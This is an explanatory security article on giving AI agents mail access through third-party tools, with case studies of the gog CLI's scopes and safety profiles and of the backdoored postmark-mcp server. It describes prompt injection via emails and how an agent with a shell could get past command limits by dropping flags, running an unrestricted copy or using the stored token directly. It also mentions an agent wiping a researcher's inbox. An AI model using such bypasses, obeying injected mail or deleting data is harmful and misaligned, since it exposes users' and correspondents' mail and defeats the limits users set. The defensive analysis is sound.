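# Security risks of giving AI agents personal data through unvetted third-party tools

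## How an agent reaches a mailbox through someone else's tool

An AI agent is a language model that runs commands and calls tools in a loop to carry out a user's task. People use agents to write software and, increasingly, to manage their mail and calendars. The model cannot access a mailbox on its own, so a program has to log in, fetch the messages and pass on the text. That program is often a third-party tool, meaning that someone other than the user, the agent's maker or the account provider wrote it. Examples include a volunteer's command-line tool, a folder of instructions from a public site, and a connector that a small company runs.

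One ordinary request shows most of the security problem. When a user asks an agent on a laptop to "summarize today's mail and meetings", quite a few people become able to read that mail, and some of them can do more than read it.

### Installing the tool

The user starts with a skill, a folder of written instructions for an agent, usually in a file named SKILL.md and often with scripts. Here, the instructions explain how to use a command-line tool (CLI), a program that takes typed commands and prints text. According to *Skills*, a manual page for the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, a skill's header can name the CLI it needs and list ways to install it, through a package manager such as Homebrew or as a direct download. The checksum that would reveal a swapped file is optional for direct downloads.

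So the user already depends on the skill's developer, the CLI's developer (who may be someone else) and the developers of every library inside the CLI. Red Hat advises developers and users to verify the integrity of all these dependencies and scan them for malware, but few people who want a summary of their mail will do this.

They also depend on the registry, the public site where they found the skill. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues collected skills from two large registries in January 2026. Both registries mainly indexed whatever their crawlers found in public code repositories, and neither enforced any vetting. Some registries do more. ClawHub, which OpenClaw uses, shows security scan results before installation.

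### Granting access

The CLI gets permission through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give an application access to an account without giving it the password. Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps*, which also covers CLIs, describes the process. The CLI opens Google's login page in the user's browser. Google shows a consent screen with the application's name and the permissions it requests. If the user agrees, Google sends a code to an address on the user's machine, where the CLI is listening, and the CLI trades the code for two tokens.

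The application sends the access token with every call to the mail service. This token soon expires. In Google's sample response it has 3,920 seconds left, a little over an hour. The refresh token, a long-lived secret, matters more because it lets the application get new access tokens without asking the user again, even when the user is away. It normally works until the user revokes it, though there are exceptions (a project still in Google's "Testing" status gets refresh tokens that last seven days). Deleting the CLI from the laptop does not by itself revoke access. The user has to revoke it in the account settings, or the program has to send Google a revocation request when it is uninstalled.

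Each permission on the consent screen is an OAuth scope, a named permission that the user grants and the provider enforces. Google offers a range of them for Gmail:

| Scope | What it permits |
|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings |
| gmail.send | Send mail on the user's behalf |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send, but not delete permanently |
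| mail.google.com | All of the above, plus immediate permanent deletion |

The summary needs only gmail.readonly and its calendar equivalent. Even these grant broad access. No scope in the list is limited to today's messages, so a program that can read this morning's mail can also read mail from ten years ago. The provider also enforces scopes only on its own servers. Google will reject a calendar token used to request the user's contacts, but once a message has reached the laptop, no scope limits where the program can send it.

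The name on Google's consent screen identifies a registration with Google, but it doesn't prove which code is running, because Google tells developers to assume that desktop programs, which every user has a copy of, cannot keep secrets. Google does review published apps. *Ensuring your security and privacy within Gmail*, a Google post from the G Suite years, describes checks on the developer and the privacy policy as well as tests of the app itself, and the scopes that read whole mailboxes still require the strictest class of verification. This review provides some assurance, but the user's package manager may have fetched a version released after it.

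### The request, step by step

With the tool in place and the consent given, the user types the request.

1. The agent finds the skill. Under the open Agent Skills format, it loads only the name and description of each skill at startup and reads the full SKILL.md when a task matches. That text goes into the model's context, the material the model works from, so the skill's author is now writing part of the model's instructions. The model provider, the company whose servers run the model, receives the skill and the request together.

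2. The agent runs the CLI. Some agents ask the user to approve each action. OpenClaw by default runs commands directly on the user's machine without prompts, as OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* acknowledges. The model may know no more about the code than the user does: in an example from Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the model Claude runs a script from a skill without ever loading the script into its context.

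3. The CLI loads the refresh token. A careful author keeps it in the operating system's keyring (Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows), which encrypts secrets and unlocks them when the user logs in. A less careful author leaves it in a plain file. From this moment the CLI and every library it has loaded can read the token.

4. The CLI exchanges the refresh token for an access token and calls the mail and calendar services. The account provider sees the calls, but it had the mail anyway. It has no sure way to tell a program that is preparing a summary from one that is copying the mailbox, because both present the same valid token.

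5. The CLI prints the messages, and the agent's software adds the printed text to the model's context. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, point out that this applies to everything a tool prints. If the author left in a debugging line that prints the token, the token goes into the context too.

6. The context goes to the model provider, unless the model runs on the user's own hardware, and the model writes the summary. The provider has now received a day of the user's correspondence, and how long it keeps it depends on its terms and the user's settings. The senders of the mail have also got something out of this step. Their words now sit in front of the model next to the user's request, and anybody who knows the address can be a sender.

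The keyring in step 3 helps protect the token from a thief who copies files off the disk. It is much less useful against malware that runs under the user's own login, and useless against the CLI, which has to read the token to work. Google also lets developers tie the refresh token to a private key, ideally one in hardware that nobody can copy off the device. A thief who has only the refresh token then can't use it, but a malicious CLI on the same laptop still can, because it can use the key as well.

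### What the tool can reach besides mail

Scopes limit what the CLI can do at Google, but not what it can do on the laptop. A program the user starts normally runs with all of the user's rights, so a tool for reading mail can also read tax returns, the keys for logging in to other machines, and any tokens other programs have left in files. This is called ambient authority, which means a program can use everything available to the account that runs it, whether or not its task requires it. Chen and colleagues apply the term to skills, which on many agents inherit environment variables (where developers often put passwords), configuration files and the network connection, without separate authorization for any of them.

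For this reason it matters where a tool's code runs. Besides CLIs and skills there is a third common form, the MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Without a sandbox, the forms compare like this:

| Form | Where its code runs | What it can reach | Who holds the mail token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLI | The user's machine | Everything the user's account can | The CLI, on that machine |
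| Skill with instructions only | It has no code; the model reads it | Whatever the agent's other tools can | Whichever tool the agent calls |
| Skill with scripts | The user's machine | Everything the user's account can | The script, or the CLI it calls |
| Local MCP server | The user's machine | Everything the user's account can | The server, on that machine |
| Remote MCP server | The operator's machines | What the agent sends it, and the mailbox behind the token | Usually the operator |

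A skill can be harmful even if it contains no scripts. If the agent can use a shell, a sentence in SKILL.md that tells it to download and run something may have the same effect as code. Limiting which skills the agent can see offers little protection. OpenClaw warns that its skill allowlist does not restrict the shell, which the user has to confine separately, and it tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code.

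MCP servers can run remotely or on the user's own computer, so their reputation for being better contained is only partly deserved. Liu and colleagues contrast skills with MCP, whose code they describe as running on separately administered servers, but this is true only of remote ones. The official Model Context Protocol guide for beginners starts with a local server that lets Claude manage files in folders the user lists. The guide warns that the server runs with the user's account permissions and can do anything to files that the user could do by hand. The server's own code therefore has to enforce the folder list, and a dishonest server could ignore it.

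Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes a design in which the host, the application the user is talking to, keeps the full conversation history, and each server receives only the context it needs. The operator of a remote mail server can't browse the user's laptop or read the rest of the chat, but it does see every message the server fetches, and it commonly stores refresh tokens for all of its customers in one place. Using a remote server therefore replaces a risk to the user's own machine with a risk at a company whose security they can't inspect.

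### Why mail is worth stealing

Most online services let people reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. Someone who can read a mailbox can request such a link for the owner's shopping account or cloud storage, open it, and take over the account. A second login factor helps if the owner has turned one on and the code doesn't also arrive by email. "Read-only" access to mail can therefore be enough to take over the owner's other accounts, even without permission to send anything.

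Invoices are useful to a thief because they show who owes money to whom, how much and by when. The messages around them show how the two sides normally write to each other. A thief who can also send from the account can reply in a real conversation, from the real address, with new bank details.

Much of any mailbox belongs, at least morally, to other people. A friend who wrote about a divorce, or a job applicant who sent a CV, never saw a consent screen and doesn't know that an agent is involved. The user can change a password and revoke a token, but can't take back ten years of emails once somebody has copied them.

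### Four ways it goes wrong

Failures along this path fall into four kinds, and a precaution against one may not prevent another. The seven cases that follow were chosen to cover all four.

The tool can be malicious. Its author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, adds code or instructions that exfiltrate data, meaning they send it to a recipient the user did not intend. This is a supply-chain attack when it reaches people through software or a service they already trust. Anthropic recommends thoroughly auditing a skill from a less trusted source before installing it, with particular attention to code dependencies and to instructions that connect the agent to outside servers. An audit can work if a competent person does it and the version they read is the version that later runs.

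A tool's author can create security risks through carelessness, without meaning any harm. The program might print a token into a log, keep the token in a file that any other program can open, or request permission to send mail when it only needs to read mail. Checking the author's intentions would not reveal these problems.

An attacker can steal the token by breaking into the company behind a remote server or by getting an infostealer (malware that collects passwords, tokens and browser sessions) onto the user's laptop. This can happen even if the tool works exactly as its author promised. The damage then depends on how much the token allows. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance warns that a stolen token with broad scopes gives access to data unrelated to the original task, and that revoking one all-purpose token interrupts everything the user has built on it, which gives people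 a reason to delay revoking it.

Finally, an attacker can put instructions in the data itself. The model receives the user's request, the skill and the day's mail as text in a single context, and it can follow a line in a message as if it were the user's instruction. This is called prompt injection. The attacker needs only the user's email address, not a token or a place in the supply chain, and the attack can happen even when every tool on the path is legitimate and well made.

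## gog, a community-written command-line tool for Google accounts

gog is a free command-line tool that reads and changes data in Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and about two dozen other Google services. Its developers built it for people, scripts and agents alike, and an agent could use it to fetch the day's mail for the summary described above. There is no sign that it is malicious, and its developers have put a lot of work into limiting what an agent can do with it. It is a useful first case because it shows how much risk remains when a tool's authors are honest.

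Peter Steinberger, who also started OpenClaw, first published gog, formally named gogcli, under his online name, steipete. In January 2026 users still installed it from his personal account. The project has since moved to OpenClaw's account, and volunteers contribute code. OpenClaw's *gogcli* (2026), the introductory page for version 0.39.0, credits three earlier tools by Mario Zechner as inspiration: gmcli for Gmail, gccli for Calendar and gdcli for Drive. It also states that gog is not affiliated with Google.

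A user of gog has to trust the channel that delivers the program, as well as the developers and their libraries. The usual installation command fetches the current version from a Homebrew package list that the project runs itself. According to an audit on OpenClaw's skill hub of a skill that installs gog this way, the code a user gets later can differ from the code the auditor assessed. The audit describes how someone who took over the package list could substitute a malicious program, which the user would then give access to their Google account. There is no report that anyone has done this.

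Version pinning (installing one exact, recorded version so that later releases do not arrive automatically) would help here. It takes some effort because the project releases new versions so often: gog went from about version 0.13 in spring 2026 to 0.39 on September 3. The move between accounts also changed the installation address, so a user following an old guide has to work out which address is real, and attackers do publish imitations of popular tools (the section on ClawHub describes some).

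### Setting it up

Most apps that connect to Gmail use one registration with Google, which the app's developer owns. With gog, every user makes their own. OpenClaw's *Quickstart* puts the whole process at five minutes:

1. The user creates a project in Google Cloud, where developers register software, and switches on the programming interfaces for the services they want.
2. They fill in the consent screen that Google will later show them, choosing "External" as the type of user.
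3. They create an OAuth client of the "Desktop app" type and download a small file containing its ID and secret.
4. They give gog this file. gog copies it to its settings folder and sets the permissions so that other accounts on the computer cannot read it.
5. They tell gog which Google account and which services to connect. Once the user has consented in the browser, gog stores the refresh token in the operating system's keyring.

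The tokens stay on the user's machine, and gog calls Google directly. This helps privacy in one respect, because gog's developers have no central store of tokens that could be stolen, whereas a company that runs a remote MCP server often does.

The keyring step works less well on a server, which may have no keyring to unlock. In that case, gog can keep the token in an encrypted file and read the file's password from an environment variable. OpenClaw tells people who run agents this way to set the variable on the agent's own process, since otherwise gog can't open the file. The encryption then protects the token from someone who copies the disk, but presumably not from the agent, which can read its own environment variables.

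### What Google verifies, and why a personal client escapes it

When a developer wants to offer an app to the public, Google asks for two kinds of verification. One covers the app's public identity (its name, logo, home page and privacy policy) and includes a check that the developer owns the web domain. The other covers the data the app requests. Google classifies scopes, the permissions an app can request, as non-sensitive, sensitive or restricted. Most of the useful Gmail scopes are restricted, including the read-only one, though permission only to send mail is classified as sensitive. For restricted scopes, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, the developer has to show that the app is of a permitted type and undergo additional reviews, which can include a security assessment.

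Google exempts personal apps with fewer than 100 users from these requirements and lets those users click through a warning when they sign in. The exemption makes sense for someone who writes a script to sort their own mail, because the developer and the user are the same person. But gog users register an app as its developer and then run code that strangers wrote.

Google also limits an unverified app to 100 new users over the lifetime of the project, and nobody can reset that count. If gog's developers shared one unverified registration with everybody, only 100 people could use it. When each user brings a separate registration, each registration has only one user and stays under the cap, so gog can become very popular without Google ever reviewing it. This is an inference from Google's rules. It doesn't imply evasion, because Google's documentation allows personal clients and gog's developers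 openly explain what they ask users to do.

The user does see a warning. Google's *Unverified apps* describes a screen that can appear before the consent screen to protect people from deceptive apps. The warning is accurate here but not very informative, because the user would see the same screen with the real gog, a tampered copy, or a malicious tool that came with the same setup instructions. Google also doesn't show an app's name on the consent screen until it has verified the app. Anyone who follows the gog guide has to click past the warning, and may well do so again the next time a guide tells them to.

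A new registration starts in the "Testing" status, where refresh tokens expire after seven days. The user's consent expires with the token, according to Google's *Manage App Audience*. An agent that summarizes the mail every morning would stop working each week until the user logged in again. OpenClaw therefore advises users to click "Publish app", which changes the status to "In production" without submitting the app for verification. The user then authorizes gog again to get a token without the seven-day limit.

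It is unclear how easily an ordinary person can do this. Google's *Manage OAuth App Branding* requires every external app in production to link to a privacy policy and a home page, which must be on a domain the developer owns. Users of rclone, a file-copying program that also asks people to create their own Google client, discuss this requirement in the forum thread *Unable to Publish Google Drive Client as Docs Advise*. One user reported that Google refused to publish the app without those links. Another succeeded with a page hosted on GitHub, but a third who tried this got an error about the domain. Someone else published without verification and clicked past the warning.

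Publishing the app also reduces security, which OpenClaw's setup instructions don't discuss. Google presumably designed the seven-day expiry for developers testing their software, but it also limits how long a stolen refresh token is useful. Someone who runs gog by hand every few weeks could leave the app in testing and log in each time with little inconvenience, but a weekly login is probably too much trouble for an agent that works unattended.

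### What the default permissions allow

If the user connects Gmail, Calendar and Drive without asking for anything narrower, gog requests these scopes:

| Scope | What a holder of the token can do |
|---|---|
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send mail, and move it to the trash, but not delete it permanently at once |
| gmail.settings.basic | See and change mail settings and filters |
| gmail.settings.sharing | Manage sensitive settings, such as who else can manage the mailbox |
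| calendar | See, change, share and delete calendars and their events |
| drive | See, change, share and delete all files in Drive |

The third row matters less than it seems to because owners of ordinary Gmail accounts can't use that scope. Google offers it only to organizations that use Google Workspace, and only through a service account, a kind of login that an administrator sets up for software.

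The rest is far more than a summary of today's mail and meetings requires. With gmail.modify alone, a thief could carry out the account takeovers and invoice fraud described earlier. The settings scope could help the thief hide the theft, since a filter can move security alerts out of the inbox before the owner sees them.

Google pushes developers toward narrower permissions when it reviews an app. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* says that apps that only upload, download or delete particular files should use the narrower drive.file scope instead of requesting broad Drive access. gog is a general-purpose tool that searches and audits whole Drives, so its developers might be able to justify broad access. But Google never asks a user with an unverified personal client for that justification, even if the user only wants to upload one report a week.

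gog is more careful about permanent deletion. The command that deletes a batch of messages for good needs the broadest Gmail scope, which isn't in the default set. A user who tries the command gets instructions for authorizing gog again with the extra permission, and OpenClaw recommends moving messages to the trash instead.

### Writing drafts without being able to send them

Many people would like an agent to read their mail and draft replies, but not to send anything until they have looked at it. Google lists no scope that allows drafting without sending. The gmail.readonly scope lets an agent read mail but not save drafts, and gmail.compose, which lets it manage drafts, also lets it send them. Even the narrow scope for Gmail add-ons, which works only while the user is interacting with the add-on, combines drafting with sending.

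So the user has to grant permission to send and then find another way to stop the agent from using it. In February 2026, *feat: compile-time safety profiles for command removal* (drewburchfield, 2026) proposed a way to do this inside gog. The proposal was a pull request, a set of code changes offered to a project's maintainers. As a cautionary tale, drewburchfield cited Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta whose inbox an agent had wiped.

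The drafts problem is a good argument for limits inside the program, because Google offers nothing better for that case. It doesn't show that such limits can replace scopes in general. Google does have a suitable scope for the morning summary, and the user only has to request it.

### Two ways to limit gog

The user can limit the permissions gog requests when they connect an account. The option `--gmail-scope send` requests permission only to send mail. With `--gmail-scope read-send`, gog can also read messages, but it can't modify the mailbox or manage its settings. Neither option solves the drafts problem, since both allow sending. The summary needs only read access to Gmail, and in January 2026 gog already had a `--readonly` option for requesting fewer scopes at login.

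The other way is to restrict which commands gog will carry out. The user can set these limits each time the program runs:

- `--readonly` makes gog refuse any request that would change data, before it contacts Google.
- `--gmail-no-send` blocks sending mail.
- `--enable-commands-exact` permits only the commands that the user lists, such as searching mail and opening a message.

The `--readonly` flag has had two meanings. In the January version, it reduced the permissions that gog requested from Google. In release 0.31.0, OpenClaw added a run-time version that leaves the token's permissions unchanged. Someone who connects an account with the default scopes and then adds `--readonly` to every search still has a token that can send mail.

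The second trap is a similarly named option, `--enable-commands`, which permits whole families of commands, so allowing `gmail` also allows `gmail send`. The exact version avoids this.

The larger problem with all of these options is that the agent usually types the command. If it can use a shell, it can leave out `--gmail-no-send`, either because it made a mistake or because a hostile email persuaded it to. gog also accepts some limits through environment variables, which saves the agent from having to remember them, but an agent with a shell can often change those as well. (gog can also mark text from emails as untrusted before the model reads it, a measure that the section on emails with instructions takes up.)

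The project addresses this with safety profiles, which are lists of permitted and forbidden commands that users build into their own copies of gog. According to gog's *Safety Profiles*, gog checks each command against the profile after interpreting it but before running its code or calling Google. Prohibitions override permissions, and a profile that permits any command blocks every command it doesn't list. No option, environment variable or settings file can change the result.

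The project supplies three profiles. "readonly" permits only reading. "full" permits everything and is mostly for testing. "agent-safe" lets an agent search, label and archive mail and write drafts, but not send or delete anything. In the drafts example, this profile allows the command that creates a draft, but the command that sends it fails with a message naming the profile. When steipete tested the build, he also tried to re-enable the sending command with `--enable-commands`, but gog still blocked it.

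drewburchfield had proposed removing forbidden commands from the program altogether. steipete instead kept them in and had gog check the profile before running them, because removing them would have meant splitting up the definition of every command and dealing with conflicts whenever the code changed. He closed the pull request on May 4, 2026, saying the core problem was solved. To make tampering harder, the build stores the rules in compiled code as numerical hashes of the command names, so an attacker would have to alter machine code rather than simply edit a readable list.

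This seems a reasonable compromise, because an agent misled by an email is unlikely to start by disassembling gog. But the check has to work correctly. In release 0.38.3, OpenClaw fixed a bug that let separate commands interfere with each other's locked settings in a profiled build.

The second difference may matter more. drewburchfield's restricted version kept its settings in a separate folder so that it would not share credentials with the ordinary gog. steipete left this out, saying it would need a new discussion. A restricted gog and an ordinary gog on the same machine can therefore apparently use the same stored login. If so, an agent blocked by the restricted copy could run the ordinary one, or download it. The operating system might ask the user before giving a stored secret to a different program, but a user who expects a request from gog may approve it.

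In March 2026, BrennerSpear reported running the unmerged code for this feature in production and published a skill, *gog Safety Profiles*, to help others build restricted versions. It said that removing the forbidden commands left "no runtime bypass possible". That may be true of the restricted program, but it doesn't cover an agent that gets the token and uses it without the program.

### Advice against narrow permissions

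gog comes with its own skill, which teaches an agent how to use it. In the copy that SkillsMP's *gog* held in May 2026, the skill advised agents to keep broad access when they renew a user's login. It recommended narrow permissions only for test accounts, accounts that belong to a bot, security experiments, and users who explicitly ask for them. Otherwise, safety should normally come from limits on commands, "not by under-scoping durable user auth". A copy that Tessl stored on August 1, 2026 still contained this advice.

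There are decent reasons for this, though the skill omits most of them. Suppose a user has connected mail, calendar and contacts, and the login expires. If the agent renews it for mail alone, the calendar stops working, and the user may not find out until they miss a meeting. A person then has to consent again in the browser, because an agent normally can't do that by itself. The skill's instruction not to reduce access *silently* is therefore hard to dispute. Command limits are also easier to adjust, since a user can allow sending for one task and forbid it for the next without returning to Google's consent screen. For drafts, no narrower scope would work, as the example above showed.

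But the advice covers much more than accidental reductions. The skill's preferred option for renewals connects all user services, so an agent that follows it may request access that the user has no use for. The user can still refuse on the consent screen, but people who have just clicked past a warning and want their agent working again may not read a long list of permissions carefully. If they approve it, the token keeps those permissions until it expires or the user revokes it, whatever limits the user puts on individual commands.

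gog's developers don't seem to have settled on one view. Their safety-profile documentation gives nearly the opposite advice: use the narrowest practical scopes, and treat a profile as an additional guard. The page for version 0.39.0 also shows users how to get "least-privilege" access to Gmail. An agent that reads only the skill would miss this.

The safety-profile documentation's approach is better than the skill's. Where Google offers a scope that fits the task, a narrow permission is inconvenient mostly at setup, and it protects the user for as long as the token exists. The skill could keep its warning about silent changes and still tell the agent to ask the user what the account is for.

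### If another program gets the token

Command limits and scopes protect against different things. gog enforces its command limits on the user's machine, while Google's servers check scopes for every program that presents the token.

A thief who wants to use gog's refresh token elsewhere also needs the ID and secret of the user's OAuth client. The token is stored in the keyring, and the client's ID and secret are in gog's settings folder. The folder's file permissions keep out other users of the computer, but a program running under the user's own login can read the ID and secret and may be able to get the token from the keyring. If it gets the token, it can call Gmail directly without running gog.

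The table compares the two situations. The last column is inferred from how OAuth works and where gog performs its checks, because the developers have not published a test of a stolen token.

| Safeguard | If the agent misuses this copy of gog | If another program has the token and client details |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly as the only Gmail scope | Google refuses to send or change mail | Google still refuses |
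| `--gmail-scope read-send` | Google refuses changes to the mailbox, but allows sending | The same |
| `--readonly` at run time | gog refuses changes, if the agent keeps the option | No protection |
| `--gmail-no-send` | gog refuses to send, if the agent keeps the option | No protection |
| Exact list of permitted commands | gog refuses everything else, if the agent keeps the list | No protection |
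| "agent-safe" profile | gog refuses to send or delete | No protection |
| Leaving the app in testing | No protection during the week | The token stops working within seven days of consent |

The skill's argument therefore depends on the agent reaching the account only through the restricted gog. That may be a fair assumption for an agent that has no shell and can call only a few fixed tools. gog has an MCP server mode for such agents, which offers specific Google functions, allows only reading by default, and gives the agent no general way to run commands. The assumption is much weaker for an agent with a shell on a personal laptop, where dozens of other programs run under the same login.

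The command limits are still worth using. An agent that starts deleting mail by mistake will most likely do it through gog, the tool it was already using, and a safety profile would block the deletions. Narrow scopes would protect better against an infostealer or a malicious library, which doesn't have to go through gog's checks.

To get a summary of today's mail and meetings, a careful user can connect the account with read-only scopes for Gmail and Calendar, leave out Drive, and give the agent a copy of gog with the "readonly" profile. If someone steals the token, they can still read the mailbox, but they can't send invoices from the user's address or change the mail filters.

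An agent that writes drafts is harder to secure. Its token has to include permission to send, so the profile protects the user only if the agent can't get the token. That requires separating the agent from the program that holds the login, for example with a container or a credential broker, which a later section covers. Neither scopes nor command limits would stop a malicious tool from copying the mail it is allowed to read.

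## postmark-mcp, an email tool that copied messages to its author

In September 2025, postmark-mcp, a small email tool for AI agents, started sending its publisher copies of the messages that agents sent with it. The tool was an MCP server distributed through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It had worked properly until one release added a single line of code. Koi, the security company that discovered the change, called it the first malicious MCP server found in real use. Narrow permissions would protect many users of gog, but they would not have prevented this.

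Companies use Postmark to send emails such as password resets, receipts and newsletters. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server on the code-hosting site GitHub so that agents could send mail through a customer's Postmark account. According to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025), another developer, with the account name phanpak, copied this code and uploaded it to npm under the same name as the original.

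### One added line

The server gives an agent four tools, for sending an email, sending an email from a template, listing the templates and showing delivery statistics. To send an email, the agent supplies a recipient, a subject and the text. The server, which runs on the user's machine, puts these into a request and sends it to Postmark with the customer's secret token.

From version 1.0.16, the request also included a BCC (blind carbon copy) to a fixed address at giftshop.club. Postmark then delivered a second copy of the email there, with any attachments, and the intended recipient couldn't see this copy.

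The line copied only outgoing mail, and none of the four tools can open an inbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* wrongly reported that the line gave the server access to all emails and let it reset passwords. However, a thief who received a copy of a password-reset email could use the link in it. Some incoming text could also get out, because an agent that answers a customer may quote the customer's message.

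Koi's phrase "every outgoing email" is slightly too broad. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) includes the full code of version 1.0.18, which adds the BCC in the ordinary sending tool but not in the template tool. Mail that a company's own software sent straight to Postmark, presumably including many password resets, was not copied either, because it never passed through the MCP server.

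The publisher could have taken much more than emails. Like other local MCP servers, the package ran with the user's full permissions, as *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) points out. The package also held the Postmark token, but nothing in version 1.0.18 sends the token or the user's files anywhere.

### Two days of good behavior

Koi warned that a tool like this can be "completely legitimate for months" before it turns malicious. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* went further and reported that the backdoor had forwarded mail for months. The dates rule this out:

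- **September 15:** phanpak publishes version 1.0.0, according to both Snyk and The Hacker News (2025), a security news site.
- **September 17:** Version 1.0.16 appears with the added line. Version 1.0.18, the last that Snyk noted, appears the same day.
- **September 25:** Koi publishes its findings. By then the package is gone from npm.

The package was clean for about two days, and the backdoored versions were available for about eight. All fifteen clean versions came out in those two days, so they did not amount to a long record.

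The package had a short history, but the account that published it gave people more reason to trust it. The account, phanpak, maintained 31 other npm packages, and its linked GitHub profile seemed to belong to a real software engineer in Paris. The copied code also still named Jabal Torres as its author. A user who looked up Torres would have found a real Postmark employee who created the genuine project but had nothing to do with the npm package.

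### Whether the publisher did it himself

Koi blames the developer who owned the account, but somebody else may have stolen it, which happens fairly often. On September 8, a week before postmark-mcp appeared, attackers who had phished the maintainer of several very popular npm packages uploaded 18 malicious versions, according to Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities*. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 that used a maintainer's stolen login or publishing token, with 41 malicious releases in total.

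In this case the evidence suggests that the publisher was responsible, rather than someone who had hijacked his account. The receiving address began with "phan", and its domain looked to Koi like another of the developer's side projects. A thief would normally collect the mail somewhere the account's owner couldn't read it. The developer didn't reply when Koi asked him for an explanation, but the package soon disappeared from npm. Infosecurity Magazine got no answer either. If he had lost control of his account, he would have had good reason to say so.

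The publisher most likely added the line deliberately, for reasons nobody else knows, but this isn't proven. He might have put his own address in the code while testing and forgotten to remove it, which would explain why he didn't try to disguise it. But in that case he should have warned his users, and he apparently didn't.

Which precautions make sense depends on whether someone stole the publisher's account. After that month's attacks, GitHub, which runs npm, announced stronger login checks and changes to publishing tokens, which make accounts harder to steal. Semgrep notes that these measures don't address people's trust in packages that were never official, and they can't stop a publisher from using his own account.

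### How much mail he received

Koi reported about 1,500 downloads a week, and The Hacker News reported a total of 1,643. The weekly and total counts are close because the package existed for only ten days.

The number of stolen emails is an estimate, which Koi openly calls a guess:

1. Of 1,500 weekly downloads, 20% are in active use, which makes 300 organizations.
2. Each organization sends 10 to 50 emails a day through the tool.
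3. The publisher therefore receives 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day.

The first step is the weakest. A download is not an organization: one developer may download a package several times, and automated mirrors and security scanners fetch new releases too. This package had many releases in two days, which would push up the count. Some of the downloads were also of clean versions. If 1% of the 1,500 downloads represented active organizations, the same calculation would give 15 organizations and 150 to 750 emails a day. (Infosecurity Magazine wrote of 15,000 users, but 20% of that would be 3,000 organizations, so this looks like a slip for 1,500.)

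Dave Ferguson, a product director at the security company ReversingLabs, thought the attack "may have been just a test", because the genuine project on GitHub had only two stars. The star count is weak evidence of how many people used the npm copy, which was easier to install. Still, a figure of thousands of emails a day seems too high for a package that was less than two weeks old.

### Why nothing raised an alarm

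Suppose an agent writes to a customer about a late delivery, and its user has to approve every message. The user sees the recipient, subject and text, finds nothing wrong, and approves the message before the server adds the BCC.

Postmark receives a valid token and an ordinary request, since companies often use BCC for legitimate purposes. The message comes from the company's usual address through a service the company has authorized, so it passes the checks mail systems use to detect forged senders. The server then returns "Email sent successfully!" to the agent, with a message ID, the intended recipient and the subject. The extra address doesn't appear in this response or in the tool's own log.

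The new line added the BCC without instructing or involving the agent, although The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* described it as telling agents to add the BCC. So a model that resisted every prompt injection would have leaked just as much mail.

Scanners were also unlikely to catch the backdoor. Snyk recommended its own MCP-Scan, which looks for problems such as harmful instructions hidden in a tool's description, but acknowledged that this attack was in the code and didn't use prompts. Many companies also check their software against the CVE list, a public catalog of security flaws. The backdoor never got a CVE number because, as PowerDMARC explains, it was deliberate behavior rather than a flaw. The public OSV database does cover malicious packages, but its entry for this one, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from September 26, when the package was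 no longer on npm.

### Why a narrower permission would not have helped

The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its task requires. postmark-mcp abused its permission to send mail, which it needed, so a token limited to sending would still have allowed the BCC.

The same attack would work with Gmail, because even the narrow gmail.send scope doesn't restrict who receives the mail. A malicious tool with that scope couldn't read old messages, but it could copy a stranger on every new message it sent. Revoking permission to send would protect the new messages too, but the tool could then no longer send email.

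### What would have helped

The easiest precaution was to check Postmark's website. Postmark had not published its MCP server on npm, so any npm package claiming to be that server was unofficial. Semgrep says that using the genuine version from GitHub would have avoided the attack. Starting from the company's documentation and following its link to the tool is important, because a user who started from the package and looked up its stated author would have found Jabal Torres and been falsely reassured.

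*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only by additions such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, the packages had different maintainers. Most of these packages are probably harmless, but users can't tell from the name which one is official. They also can't count on the sites that list MCP servers to vet them. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security company OX found no marketplace vetting across 15,465 indexed servers.

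Checking the publisher helps little with a community tool like gog, which has no official version to compare it with. It also fails when attackers compromise the real publisher. In September 2026, *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported malicious code in packages belonging to MemOS, a memory system for AI agents, including a plugin for OpenClaw. A user who confirmed that the plugin came from MemOS would still have installed the malware.

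Version pinning is the usual defense against a safe tool that later becomes malicious, and it would have protected anyone who had pinned postmark-mcp to version 1.0.15. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* says that users commonly let their agent start the newest version of an MCP server instead, and that these users began leaking mail without knowing it.

But pinning would have protected fewer people than this suggests. For eight of the package's ten days, the newest version contained the backdoor. Someone who found the tool on September 20 and conscientiously pinned the current version would have pinned the malicious one. (They would also have needed to check the version with npm, because the code of 1.0.18 identifies itself to the agent's software as version 1.0.0.)

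A waiting period would have worked better. A user who refused any release less than two weeks old could never have installed postmark-mcp, and some package managers can enforce such a rule. But a waiting period also delays security fixes, and it relies on somebody else finding the problem in the meantime, as Koi did here.

Neither precaution carries over to a remote MCP server, where the operator can change the code at any time. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that the protocol has no version pinning even for the descriptions of a server's tools, so a server may behave differently after an audit. Pinned descriptions would not have exposed this backdoor, though, since the sending tool's description didn't need to change. (Skills can also change after approval, as a later section shows.)

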